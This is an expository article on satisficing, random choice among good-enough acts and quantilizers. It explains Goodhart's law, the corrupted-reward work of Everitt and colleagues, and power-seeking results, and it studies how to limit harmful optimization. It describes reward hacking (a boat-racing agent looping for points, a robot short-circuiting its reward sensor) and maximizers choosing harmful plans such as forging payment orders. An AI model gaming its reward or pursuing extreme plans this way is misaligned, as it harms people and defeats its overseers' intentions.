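# Choosing at Random Among Acceptable Acts: Uniform Draws and Quantilizers

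## The problem of picking one act from many that are good enough

An agent that need not do the best it can could work out which acts are good enough and then choose one of them at random. A uniform draw gives every acceptable act the same probability. A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a base distribution (roughly, how likely a person would be to take each act) and draws from the highest-scoring part of it. People could use either rule, but most of the interest in quantilizers comes from AI research, where an agent may have a million acts to choose from and a poor idea of what is wrong with some of them.

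### Where acceptable sets come from

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behaviour that aims at an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that the target is then a range of outcomes, not a single point. An agent may behave differently once it has reached that range. For example, foraging animals tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls short of what they need, and reliable ones when they have enough.

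The usual everyday example in the philosophical literature is shopping. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum imagines a shopper who finds a decent pair of shoes in the second store and buys it. A friend points out that one of Toronto's dozens of other shoe stores very probably sells a nicer pair for less, but the shopper keeps the shoes because they are good enough. Tenenbaum's general rule is that there is some threshold option such that the agent may choose anything at least as good as it, simply because it is at least that good, even when something better is available. Most satisficing rules likewise permit such a choice without requiring it, and hardly anyone holds that a person ought to pass up a better option she knows about.

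In symbols, let A be the set of acts open to the agent, and let U(a) be the *score* of act a, meaning the agent's own estimate of how good that act is. With a threshold t, the *acceptable set* is

S = {a in A : U(a) ≥ t}.

The threshold can be absolute, like a fixed sum of money, or comparative, like nine tenths of the best score available. An absolute threshold may be higher than the score of any act available to the agent, which leaves the acceptable set empty. Tenenbaum notes that the agent may then have to maximize.

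Ethics also produces sets of acceptable acts. Satisficing consequentialism places the threshold for permissible action below the optimum in at least some circumstances. It responds to the objection that if only the act with the best consequences is right, an evening at the cinema is wrong because the money would do more good elsewhere, which many people find absurd. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case describes satisficing as making room for supererogatory acts, which are good acts beyond what duty requires, though he denies that it makes the theory less demanding. Ordinary moral permissions also leave many acceptable acts, even without a theory of satisficing. Someone who ought to give to some good cause, but may keep most of her income, has hundreds of permissible gifts to choose from and no instruction about which to make.

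Tenenbaum's example of a house sale shows why it is disputed whether stopping at good enough is ever rational. A seller who accepts $150,000 seems reasonable, even if she expects that a longer wait would bring more. But if she had written offers for $150,000 and $160,000, signing the lower one would be plainly irrational, other things being equal. So "it was good enough" cannot fully explain the first sale. Defenders of maximizing point to the drawbacks of waiting. The seller also wants peace of mind, so she satisfices on price while maximizing over everything she cares about. They can even allow her a range of acceptable prices, since a rule of thumb does not distinguish between nearby stopping points and her preferences between profit and convenience may be imprecise. But the two written offers remain a problem for any agent that ranks its acts and then declines the top one, because such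 an agent needs a reason to distrust its ranking.

### Choosing and picking

An agent with a set of acceptable acts must still select one. In *Picking and Choosing*, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser (1977) distinguished two ways of doing this that people treat as the same in ordinary speech. By their definition, as quoted by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes. She picks when her preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours one option over another.

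Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, recalls two old stock examples, al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates and Buridan's ass between two equal piles of hay. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, used the example of a guest who may take one candy from a bowl of identical candies. The guest prefers a candy to no candy but has no reason to take any particular one. Leibniz concluded that in "things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", since a choice must have a reason.

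Picking can still be rational. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) finds three cases of this in the 1977 paper. A shopper takes one of several identical cans of pickles. A contestant picks between two doors, one of which has a treasure behind it; the difference matters a great deal, but she cannot detect it. A traveller could compare hotels and find reasons to prefer one, but she books without doing so because the comparison would take more time and effort than she wants to spend.

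Unlike the pickles, acts in an acceptable set usually differ in score, and the agent could rank them. They are alike only in having passed the same test. If some of them do harm that the agent cannot detect, the agent is like the contestant in front of the doors, except that some doors hide a disaster instead of a treasure.

Someone with several acceptable acts must still decide how to pick one. Pettigrew observes that people often settle this in advance with second-order rules, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup. The philosopher Philip Pettit's version of satisficing, which Tenenbaum mentions, is roughly another such rule: take the first option above the threshold. These rules prevent dithering, but they make the result depend on the order of the shelf or of the search, which may have nothing to do with how good the acts are. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes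 picking from randomizing and lists both, along with deferring and judging, among the ways of deciding when reasons run out. A lottery has known odds, unlike a pick made on a whim, so one can calculate how much harm to expect from it.

### Why not take the top score?

A *maximizer* is an agent that always takes the act with the highest score. A *satisficer* may take any act whose score reaches the threshold. If scores perfectly measured how good acts are, no agent could do better than a maximizer, and the seller with two written offers should take the higher one.

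The case against maximizing is that an act's score can leave out harm the act does. Taylor, who was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015): a machine tasked with winning money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. The *hidden cost* of an act, c(a), is the harm that its score, U(a), leaves out. If both use the same units, the act's real value is U(a) − c(a). Hidden cost is never negative, so the real value can be lower than the score but not higher. The agent knows only U(a).

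What a measure omits matters most at the extremes. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among middling acts, a higher score usually means a better act. A search for the very highest score also finds acts that score well because of what the measure omits, and a harder search finds more of them. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) recounts. The extremal variant, in which the link between measure and goal breaks down outside the usual range, bears most directly on maximizers. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the severity of the problem depends on the errors in the measure. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the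 real goal, pushing the measure higher stops helping. If they are more common still, the expected real value falls as the score rises, in the worst case without limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result of this kind for very capable agents. They give conditions under which maximizing virtually any fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information about what she wants. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get one code change accepted, let alone do serious damage. Random behaviour is therefore safe under their conditions, and the danger comes from competence. They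 also show that capping the agent's capabilities at the right level averts catastrophe and produces something of value.

This does not justify choosing at random among acceptable acts. The random agent in the model has no information about the objective or the environment, whereas every act in an acceptable set has already passed a test on its score, and a dangerous act may have passed it easily.

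### Why a threshold is not yet a decision rule

An agent that accepts any "good enough" act may still choose an extreme one. *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the standard example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. The operators want it to paint one car and then stop, not fill the galaxies with pink cars.

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so further pink cars add nothing. A maximizer may still take extreme measures, because it can never be entirely certain that a car is pink. It prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999, and converting all reachable matter into pink cars might raise the probability a little more.

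If the AI may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can choose the sensible plan of buying a tin of paint and painting the car. But it can also choose the plan with a success probability of 0.99999999, because the threshold sets a minimum score and limits nothing else. At many points in its reasoning, the AI would find it just as easy to take the highest-ranking solution as a random high-ranking one. Replacing itself with a maximizer would probably count as good enough too.

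Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough to meet its goal. It might press the button and do nothing else. It might also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese before pressing the button, or write a gigantic piece of Harry Potter fan fiction along the way. All of these meet the goal, so designers who expect the agent to do the minimum are assuming a preference they never gave it.

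Moral philosophers have run into the same problem. *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that each permits an agent to bring about a suboptimal outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that saving eight of ten people is good enough. It then seems permissible for a bystander to hold back a lifeboat that was about to rescue all ten, provided that eight survive, because that outcome still meets the threshold.

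A full decision rule must therefore specify not only the set S but also a probability for each act, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A satisficer that always takes the first acceptable act it finds gives that act probability 1, while a satisficer that happens to maximize gives probability 1 to the top-ranked act. Both respect the threshold, but their consequences can be very different.

### A worked example: the school roof

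Suppose an agent must raise money for a new school roof and has 1,000,000 plans to pick from. Most are idle and raise nothing, such as holding meetings that lead nowhere. Ordinary plans include bake sales and sponsored runs. An excellent plan might combine a careful grant application with an appeal to former pupils. Bizarre plans bring in the most money by means that hardly anyone would consider, such as emptying the parents' bank accounts with forged payment orders. The agent's score depends only on the money raised, so the harm a plan does will not lower it.

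| Kind of plan | Number of plans | Score of each (U) | Probability that a person takes a plan of this kind | Hidden cost of each (c) | Acceptable at threshold 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 990,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | No |
| Ordinary | 90 | 6 | 0.35 | 0 | Yes |
| Excellent | 10 | 9 | 0.0499 | 0 | Yes |
| Bizarre | 9,900 | 10 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | Yes |
| All plans | 1,000,000 | | 1 | | |

Each probability is the total for one kind of plan. The 0.35 for ordinary plans covers all 90 together, and the 0.0001 for bizarre plans means that one person in ten thousand would choose a bizarre plan. With the threshold at 5, the acceptable set contains 90 + 10 + 9,900 = 10,000 plans.

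A maximizer is certain to take a bizarre plan, because the 9,900 bizarre plans tie for the highest score, 10. It still has to pick one of them, but how it picks makes no difference, because each does a hidden harm of 1,000. The real value of the result is 10 − 1,000 = −990. The maximizer passes over ten excellent plans, each worth 9, to gain one point of score.

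## Drawing uniformly from the acceptable acts: procedure and guarantee

The simplest alternative to taking the top-scoring act is to choose at random among the acceptable acts, ignoring differences in their scores. The agent sets a threshold t, forms the acceptable set S and draws one act from it. Each act in S has probability 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of acts in the set. With 10,000 acceptable plans for the school roof, each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance, whether it scores 6, 9 or 10.

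The agent can draw acts uniformly from the whole set A and keep the first one that passes the test, without having to list S. By symmetry, it is equally likely to keep any of the acceptable acts. One school roof plan in a hundred is acceptable, so this takes 100 draws on average. Pettit's rule of taking the first option above the threshold therefore amounts to a uniform draw if the agent examines the options in random order.

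Setting the threshold requires some evidence about which scores are good enough. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), for example, a reward model (a program that scores answers) rated a language model's answers, and GPT-4 judged what share of the answers in each score range was harmless. The paper suggests a threshold of about −12 on that reward model's scale and recommends clearing it instead of maximizing the score. Answers above this threshold are often harmless, but some may still be harmful.

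If the acceptability test is right, every act in S is good enough, and the agent may take whichever one it draws. The danger is that an act can pass the test and still do harm. Call an act *harmful* if its hidden cost is above zero, and let m be the number of harmful acts in S.

### The guarantee and its proof

A uniform draw selects a harmful act with probability m/|S|, because each of the m harmful acts has probability 1/|S| and the agent takes only one act. This holds whichever acts are harmful and however high they score. If no act does more than C in hidden harm, the expected hidden harm is at most C × m/|S|.

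A stronger result holds when an adversary who knows the agent's rule chooses which m acts in S will be harmful, but must choose before the draw. In that case, no other probability distribution over S can guarantee a lower chance of harm than the uniform one.

To prove this, take any distribution over S and list the acts from most to least probable. The adversary makes the first m acts on the list harmful. The average probability of an act in S is 1/|S|, and the m most probable acts average at least that much, so their total probability is at least m/|S|. When m is smaller than |S|, the total equals m/|S| only if all acts are equally probable, so the uniform draw is the only rule that achieves the minimum.

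Suppose there are ten acceptable acts and the adversary can make two of them harmful. A uniform draw does harm with probability 0.2. An agent that gives half its probability to a favourite act and splits the rest evenly among the other nine does harm with probability 0.56, because the adversary will choose the favourite and one other. An agent that always takes the same act is certain to do harm.

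The adversary must not know the outcome of the draw. Otherwise he could wait for the draw and make the selected act harmful, and randomizing would be useless. Research on multi-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, makes the same assumption. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), an adversary with a limited budget can alter the expected payoff of each option but has no access to the player's randomness.

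The guarantee is also weak when the ratio m/|S| is large. The agent can follow the rule without knowing m, but it cannot tell how safe the rule is without some upper limit on m. For the school roof, 9,900 of the 10,000 acceptable plans are bizarre, so a uniform draw does harm with probability 0.99, even though no other rule could do better against an adversary who was free to choose which 9,900 plans to make harmful.

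### When randomizing helps

Drawing uniformly does not reduce the risk of harm if every group of m acts in S is equally likely to be the harmful group. Each act then has the same chance, m/|S|, of being harmful, so an agent that always takes the first act on its list runs the same risk as one that draws uniformly.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Quicksort, a standard algorithm for sorting lists. Quicksort sorts n items in time proportional to n log n on average, but some orderings push the time up to n². The basic algorithm is fine if the items arrive in random order. If they might arrive in a bad order, it is safer to shuffle them first, because then no particular input is consistently slow.

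A search for high scores can have much the same effect as someone planting harmful acts on purpose, though usually nobody is doing so. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, while it lost every race. They also imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In both cases, the errors are exactly where a maximizer will go, which would be very unlikely if errors were scattered at random.

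*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) sets out a general argument against randomizing before looking for exceptions. If an agent can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world, it can calculate the expected utility of each act. The expected utility of a lottery over acts is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The agent can therefore do at least as well by choosing a single act with the highest expected utility. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who believes that her opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock should play paper every time.

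The argument assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the agent's strategy. If the opponent learns the player's probabilities before moving, the player should play all three options with equal probability. The adversary in the proof above is such an opponent. Where there is no such dependence, Icard finds two good reasons to randomize. The first applies when the agent has no more time to think and its best-looking option involves a lottery. A penalty taker cannot work out a reliable theory of the goalkeeper in a fraction of a second, but picking a side at random at least guarantees him an even chance of going the right way.

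The second reason is limited memory. Icard imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs and wants to save wear on the car, at some risk of a fine. With the costs he assumes, the best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, which costs about 27.1. A driver who cannot remember what she did at earlier signs cannot follow that plan. But if she drives through each sign with probability 0.1, her expected cost is about 27.4, compared with 28.1 if she always stops and 70 if she never does.

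The second reason matters little to an agent that draws only once from an acceptable set. The first may well apply, because the agent knows that some acceptable acts could be harmful but cannot tell which. If it had good evidence that acts with middling scores were safer, it should choose one of those instead of drawing at random.

### Everitt and colleagues' corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues applied the uniform draw to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do from rewards. Their agent moves between states, such as positions on a map, and each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A state is *corrupt* if the two differ. The agent sees only the observed reward, while its designers care about the true one. Everitt and colleagues call their agent "quantilising", after Taylor's proposal, but it draws uniformly from all states whose observed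 reward reaches a threshold.

They measure performance by *regret*, the average true reward per step that the agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true rewards. If corruption is unlimited, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This is because every world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. Whatever the agent gains in one world, it loses in the other. The house robot, for example, cannot tell whether the reward it observes in the shower is wrong or the reward for baking cakes is.

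To get a positive result, Everitt and colleagues make these assumptions about a world with N states:

- At most m of the states are corrupt. (They write q for this number.)
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- The agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the states have a true reward below x, so at least half the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

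Everitt and colleagues construct worlds that satisfy all of these assumptions, but in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has a regret close to 1, the worst possible. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does just as badly. It seeks the observed value that seems the best evidence of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may display that value.

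The uniform agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then draws one state from the set S of states with an observed reward of at least t, goes there and stays. The agent has to draw from states rather than routes, because many routes may lead to the same corrupt state.

The regret bound follows from the m/|S| guarantee in a few steps. With probability at least 1 − m/|S|, the agent draws a state that is not corrupt, and that state pays at least t. In the worst case, the corrupt states pay nothing. The average true reward is therefore at least

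t × (1 − m/|S|).

Because high rewards are common, S contains at least (1 − t)N states. (Corruption could hide a good state by lowering its observed reward, but that uses up one of the m corrupt states, and the final bound still holds.) Substituting this for |S| gives an average true reward of at least

t × (1 − m/((1 − t)N)).

A higher threshold raises the reward of a good draw, but it also shrinks S, which makes a corrupt draw more likely. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best compromise, t = 1 − √(m/N). With this threshold the true reward is at least (1 − √(m/N))². No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so

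regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Roughly half of this bound comes from accepting states with rewards slightly below the maximum, and the other half from the chance, at most about 1 in 32, of landing in a corrupt state. The bound rises to 0.36 when 4% of the states are corrupt and to 0.75 when 25% are.

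Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent usually cannot stay in one state and collect high rewards, except in bandits and toy problems. They also give a version of the agent that does not need this assumption, but its bound can be much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Exploration is also a problem, because the agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, before it draws. This is harmless if a corrupt state merely gives no true reward while the agent is in it, but an agent that tried every plan for the school roof would empty the parents' bank accounts before it drew a plan at random.

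### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tested the agent in a gridworld of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four other tiles were good, with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the uniform agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The first took the action with the highest estimate, except for 10% of moves made at random. The second used softmax, which chooses actions with higher estimates more often but doesn't always take the highest. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps each.

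The table gives the average true reward. The last column shows what an exactly even draw among the good tiles and the corrupt tile would earn. With four good tiles, for example, it is 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72.

| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Uniform agent, t = 0.2 | Uniform agent, t = 0.5 | Uniform agent, t = 0.8 | Exactly even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |
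| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, so its observed reward was about 0.92 but its true reward was close to zero. With four good tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the uniform agent had almost the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.765.

The standard deviation around the 0.765 average was 0.32, which is what one would expect if about 85 of the 100 runs ended on a good tile and the other 15 on the corrupt one. Hardly any single run would then score close to the average. An agent that draws once and stays put either does well or gets nothing, so someone who can run it only once has to accept that risk.

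With only one good tile, the results do not match the theory. An even draw between two tiles should earn 0.45, but with a threshold of 0.8 the agent earned 0.049. That is more than Q-learning earned, but only about a ninth of the expected amount. The threshold should not have mattered either, since 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all lie between the 0.1 of an empty tile and the 0.9 of a good one, so the same tiles are acceptable under all three. The shortfall, which Everitt and colleagues do not explain, suggests that their agent did not draw evenly from the acceptable tiles. The regret bound cannot be used to check this, because it assumes that high rewards are common, and most tiles in the gridworld paid only 0.1.

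Later work on corrupted rewards often studies an easier kind of error. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) both use the Huber contamination model, in which an adversary occasionally replaces an observation with an arbitrary value. The 2025 paper includes a test on an 8 × 8 gridworld with occasional false spikes in the reward for reaching the goal. A learner can filter out these spikes because most of its readings are accurate. The shower gives the house robot the same false reading every time, so more readings will not help.

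### Is it wrong to risk a worse act?

Bradley's objection to satisficing consequentialism, that it permits an agent to prevent a better outcome for no reason, also applies to the lottery. Suppose the school roof example has no bizarre plans, so the acceptable set contains only 90 ordinary plans that score 6 and 10 excellent plans that score 9, none with a hidden drawback. A uniform draw selects an ordinary plan nine times out of ten, so its expected score is 6.3. That is 2.7 points less than the school would get from an excellent plan, and the school gains nothing in return.

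Some satisficers reply to Bradley that an agent may do less than the best to spare herself a sacrifice. Bradley argues that this reply does not save the theory. It would not help here either, since an excellent plan need not require more sacrifice than an ordinary one. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, accepts Bradley's objection to the usual versions of the theory and concludes that morality should allow worse outcomes only when there is a good reason for them. Tenenbaum similarly distinguishes a blanket permission to take anything good enough from one that depends on some feature of the situation. He finds the blanket permission very implausible, since it would let the house seller sign the lower of her two written offers.

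A defender of the lottery can say that protection against error is the reason. An agent that suspects its scores of leaving out serious harm gives up some score to avoid the acts where that harm is most likely to be. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the numbers. Let h be the chance that the top-scoring act is harmful, and let C be the hidden cost of a harmful act. The lottery has the higher expected value when

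(h − m/|S|) × C > highest score − average score in S.

In the cleaned-up example, the difference in scores is 2.7. If a harmful plan would do 1,000 units of harm, as the bizarre plans did, the lottery is worthwhile once the top plan is at least 0.27 percentage points more likely to be harmful than a randomly drawn one. So when the possible harm is large, even slight doubt about the top scores can justify the lottery.

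This reply works only if the agent has some reason to distrust its scores. In Bradley's lifeboat case, the bystander knows that leaving the boat alone will save all ten people. There is no error to guard against, so holding the boat back is still wrong, and so is tossing a coin to decide. Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain why the agent should draw lots instead of using its suspicions directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes the direct approach with language models. A system that generates several answers and selects the highest-scoring one may pick an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The paper lowers the scores of unusual answers, where the reward model is least reliable, and then selects the highest-scoring one. This requires some way of recognizing suspicious answers, which an agent drawing uniformly does not need.

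Some people may object to the lottery even when the calculations favour it. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) says that tossing a coin seems entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often seems inappropriate for the dilemma of Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Wang thinks the student is under pressure to deliberate further. Icard cites research by Keren and Teigen which found that people are reluctant to leave significant, morally charged decisions to chance even when they judge the options equally good. But he also notes that people often regard random decisions as fairer, because nobody's motives can influence the result.

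## Why a uniform draw over a vast action space favours bizarre acts

A uniform draw from all the acts open to an agent mostly produces useless noise. Restricting the draw to acceptable acts ensures success, but favours whichever kind of success the agent can achieve in the most ways. In a very large action space, that may be a kind nobody intended.

In the school roof example, an agent that draws from all 1,000,000 plans picks an idle plan, which raises nothing, 99% of the time. It picks a bizarre plan slightly less than 1% of the time, so the expected hidden cost is 9.9. If it draws only from the acceptable plans, it picks a bizarre one 99% of the time, so the expected hidden cost is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The average score in the acceptable set is about 9.96, so the expected real value is about −980, hardly better than the maximizer's −990.

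The acceptability test makes drawing a bizarre plan a hundred times more likely, because it removes 990,000 harmless idle plans and no bizarre ones. There are still 99 bizarre plans for every ordinary or excellent one. A stricter threshold makes a bizarre draw even more likely. A threshold of 7 also removes the ordinary plans, and 9,900 of the remaining 9,910 plans are bizarre.

### Random steps and random destinations

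Random choice can be dangerous, though people often find this hard to believe because an agent that acts at random usually achieves nothing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Random turns soon put the car in a ditch, while a driver with a random destination drives competently the whole way and may end up very far from home.

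Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, could not train an agent to leave the first room. They consider an agent that picks at random one of the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then plays to reach that screen. Leaving the first room opens up new rooms and new combinations of items and points, so the great majority of the possible screens lie outside it. The agent will therefore very probably leave, which requires skilled play.

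An agent that draws from an acceptable set is like the driver with a random destination. Every plan in the set works, at least as measured by the score, and the agent carries out whichever one it draws. The risk therefore depends on what most of those plans are like.

### Why harmful successes can outnumber harmless ones

One reason is that plans differ in how many details they leave free. Suppose a full description of a plan takes 1,000 bits, each settling a choice between two options. If a plan works only when 100 of the bits have particular values, the other 900 are free, and the plan has 2^900 variants. A plan that works only when 200 bits have particular values has 2^800 variants. A uniform draw is therefore 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely to land on a variant of the first plan.

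Harmless plans may well be more demanding, because they have to meet conditions that the score ignores. A fundraiser that has to be legal, honest and safe for the children can fail in more ways than one that only has to bring in money. If each extra condition rules out half of the remaining variants, then with 30 conditions a uniform draw is about a billion times less likely to pick a harmless plan than to pick any plan that brings in the money.

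Free details can also spoil a plan that is sensible in outline. Suppose a 1,000-bit plan for a bake sale needs 100 particular bits to succeed, and ten of the other 900 concern things that parents care about but the score does not measure, such as whether the labels mention nuts. A uniform draw sets these ten bits at random, so if each has one harmless setting, only 1 in 1,024 successful plans is harmless in all ten. A person would settle them by habit and common sense. The Harry Potter fan fiction that Armstrong's agent writes on its way to making one paperclip is an example of a free detail.

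A second reason is that no test of acceptability is perfect. Suppose there are 10^12 plans, of which 10^4 are good, and a test passes all the good ones but also passes one bad plan in a million. The test then admits about 10^6 bad plans, so only about 1% of the acceptable set is good. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false alarms. For half of the acceptable plans to be good, the test could pass only one bad plan in 100 million.

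A larger action space requires a more accurate test. If allowing longer descriptions multiplies the number of bad plans by a thousand and adds no good ones, the test's error rate must fall by a factor of a thousand to keep the same share of good plans among those that pass. Some of the bad plans that pass will fail to raise money but do no harm, so the share of bad plans may overstate the share of harmful ones.

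Third, many acts may lead to the same harmful result. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states and n actions. One action leads to an honest state whose reward is just under 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. If there are 100 actions, an agent that picks one at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time. Softmax and Q-learning with occasional random moves also spend nearly all their time there, because they randomize over actions and assign higher values to the 99 bad ones. An agent that instead draws uniformly from the two states reaches the honest one half the time, so it loses only about half of the available reward.

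For the same reason, Everitt and colleagues warn against drawing at random from high-reward *policies*, which are complete rules for what to do in each state. If there are many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, many policies may earn high rewards there, while policies that avoid it earn relatively little. A draw from the highest-reward policies then only selects among ways of exploiting the same error.

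Their solution is to ensure that the policies in the draw earn their rewards in different states. The agent assigns each policy its own non-overlapping group of states, each of which must contribute a minimum share of the policy's observed reward. For instance, if a policy loops through four states and receives a reward of 1 in two of them and nothing in the others, those two states can form its group. The agent then draws a state from all the groups combined and follows the policy whose group contains it. A policy with more states in its group is more likely to be chosen, which makes sense because it would earn nothing only if all of those states were corrupt.

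### How the list of acts sets the odds

A draw is uniform only relative to a list, and someone has to decide what counts as one item on that list. In Everitt and colleagues' example, drawing states instead of actions changed the odds from 99% to 50% in the same world.

Suppose the 9,900 bizarre plans for the school roof are really ten schemes, each with 990 trivial variants. The designer could list each scheme once. She could keep the bizarre plans as they are but split every ordinary plan into 10,000 versions with slightly different timetables. Or she could list only the three kinds of plan and let the agent draw one of those. The table shows the effect of a uniform draw in each case.

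| How the designer lists the acceptable plans | Ordinary | Excellent | Bizarre | Chance of a bizarre plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 90 | 10 | 9,900 | 99% | 990 |
| One entry for each bizarre scheme | 90 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 10,000 timetables for each ordinary plan | 900,000 | 10 | 9,900 | 1.1% | 11 |
| One entry for each kind of plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 333 |

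The m/|S| guarantee holds in every row, but both m and |S| depend on the list.

Philosophers have long known a similar problem with the *principle of indifference*, under which a person with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should consider them equally probable. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with a side of at most 1 cm also has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4, and a volume of at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8. The probability is therefore 1/4 if all areas are equally probable, and 1/8 if all volumes are. The principle provides no way to decide between these answers.

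The principle is about what to believe, so a person who sees the problem can decline to name a probability. An agent that chooses acts at random can't decline, because it needs a list to draw from. The designer who writes that list has in effect chosen a base distribution, even if she thought she was being neutral. Quantilizers with a human-like base distribution avoid this difficulty, because splitting a bake sale into 10,000 timetables divides the probability that a person would hold one among the timetables without changing the total.

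Drawing from states does not remove the problem either. If the house robot's description of the world recorded the temperature of the shower water to a hundredth of a degree, standing in the shower would count as thousands of states and standing in the kitchen as only one.

### Do satisficers tend to keep their options open?

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result about agents that face a larger and a smaller set of possible outcomes. The result covers satisficers, which they define more narrowly than most authors do. Their satisficer considers *outcome lotteries*, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and draws uniformly from those with an expected utility of at least t. Tenenbaum's shopper, who did not draw lots, would not count. This is a uniform draw from an acceptable set, but the set contains distinct lotteries instead of acts, so a thousand acts that lead to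 the same lottery count only once. The theorem shows that a bias towards larger sets remains even without these duplicates.

Their main example is the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3, so two of the three are acceptable. There are six ways to assign the utilities. In two of them, death has a utility of 0, and the satisficer is certain to survive. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, and the satisficer survives half the time. Its average chance of survival is 2/3, and no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

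The theorem generalizes this. Let A and B be sets of outcome lotteries, where B contains n copies of A. This means roughly that one can turn A into n different parts of B by relabelling outcomes. The two fruits, for example, are two copies of death. If we permute the values of any utility function among the outcomes in every possible way, the permutations under which the satisficer is more likely to choose from B outnumber those under which it is more likely to choose from A by at least n to 1. To prove this, Turner and Tadepalli take each utility function that favours death and swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or that of the apple. Each swap produces a different utility function that favours survival.

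The same result holds for quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the outcome lotteries, for agents that take the best of several uniform draws, for maximizers, and even for agents that minimize utility. Optimizing less hard therefore does not remove the tendency. The tendency depends on whether the agent is *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its utilities can redirect it from one set of outcomes to the other. An agent that always turns left, whatever its utilities, is not retargetable.

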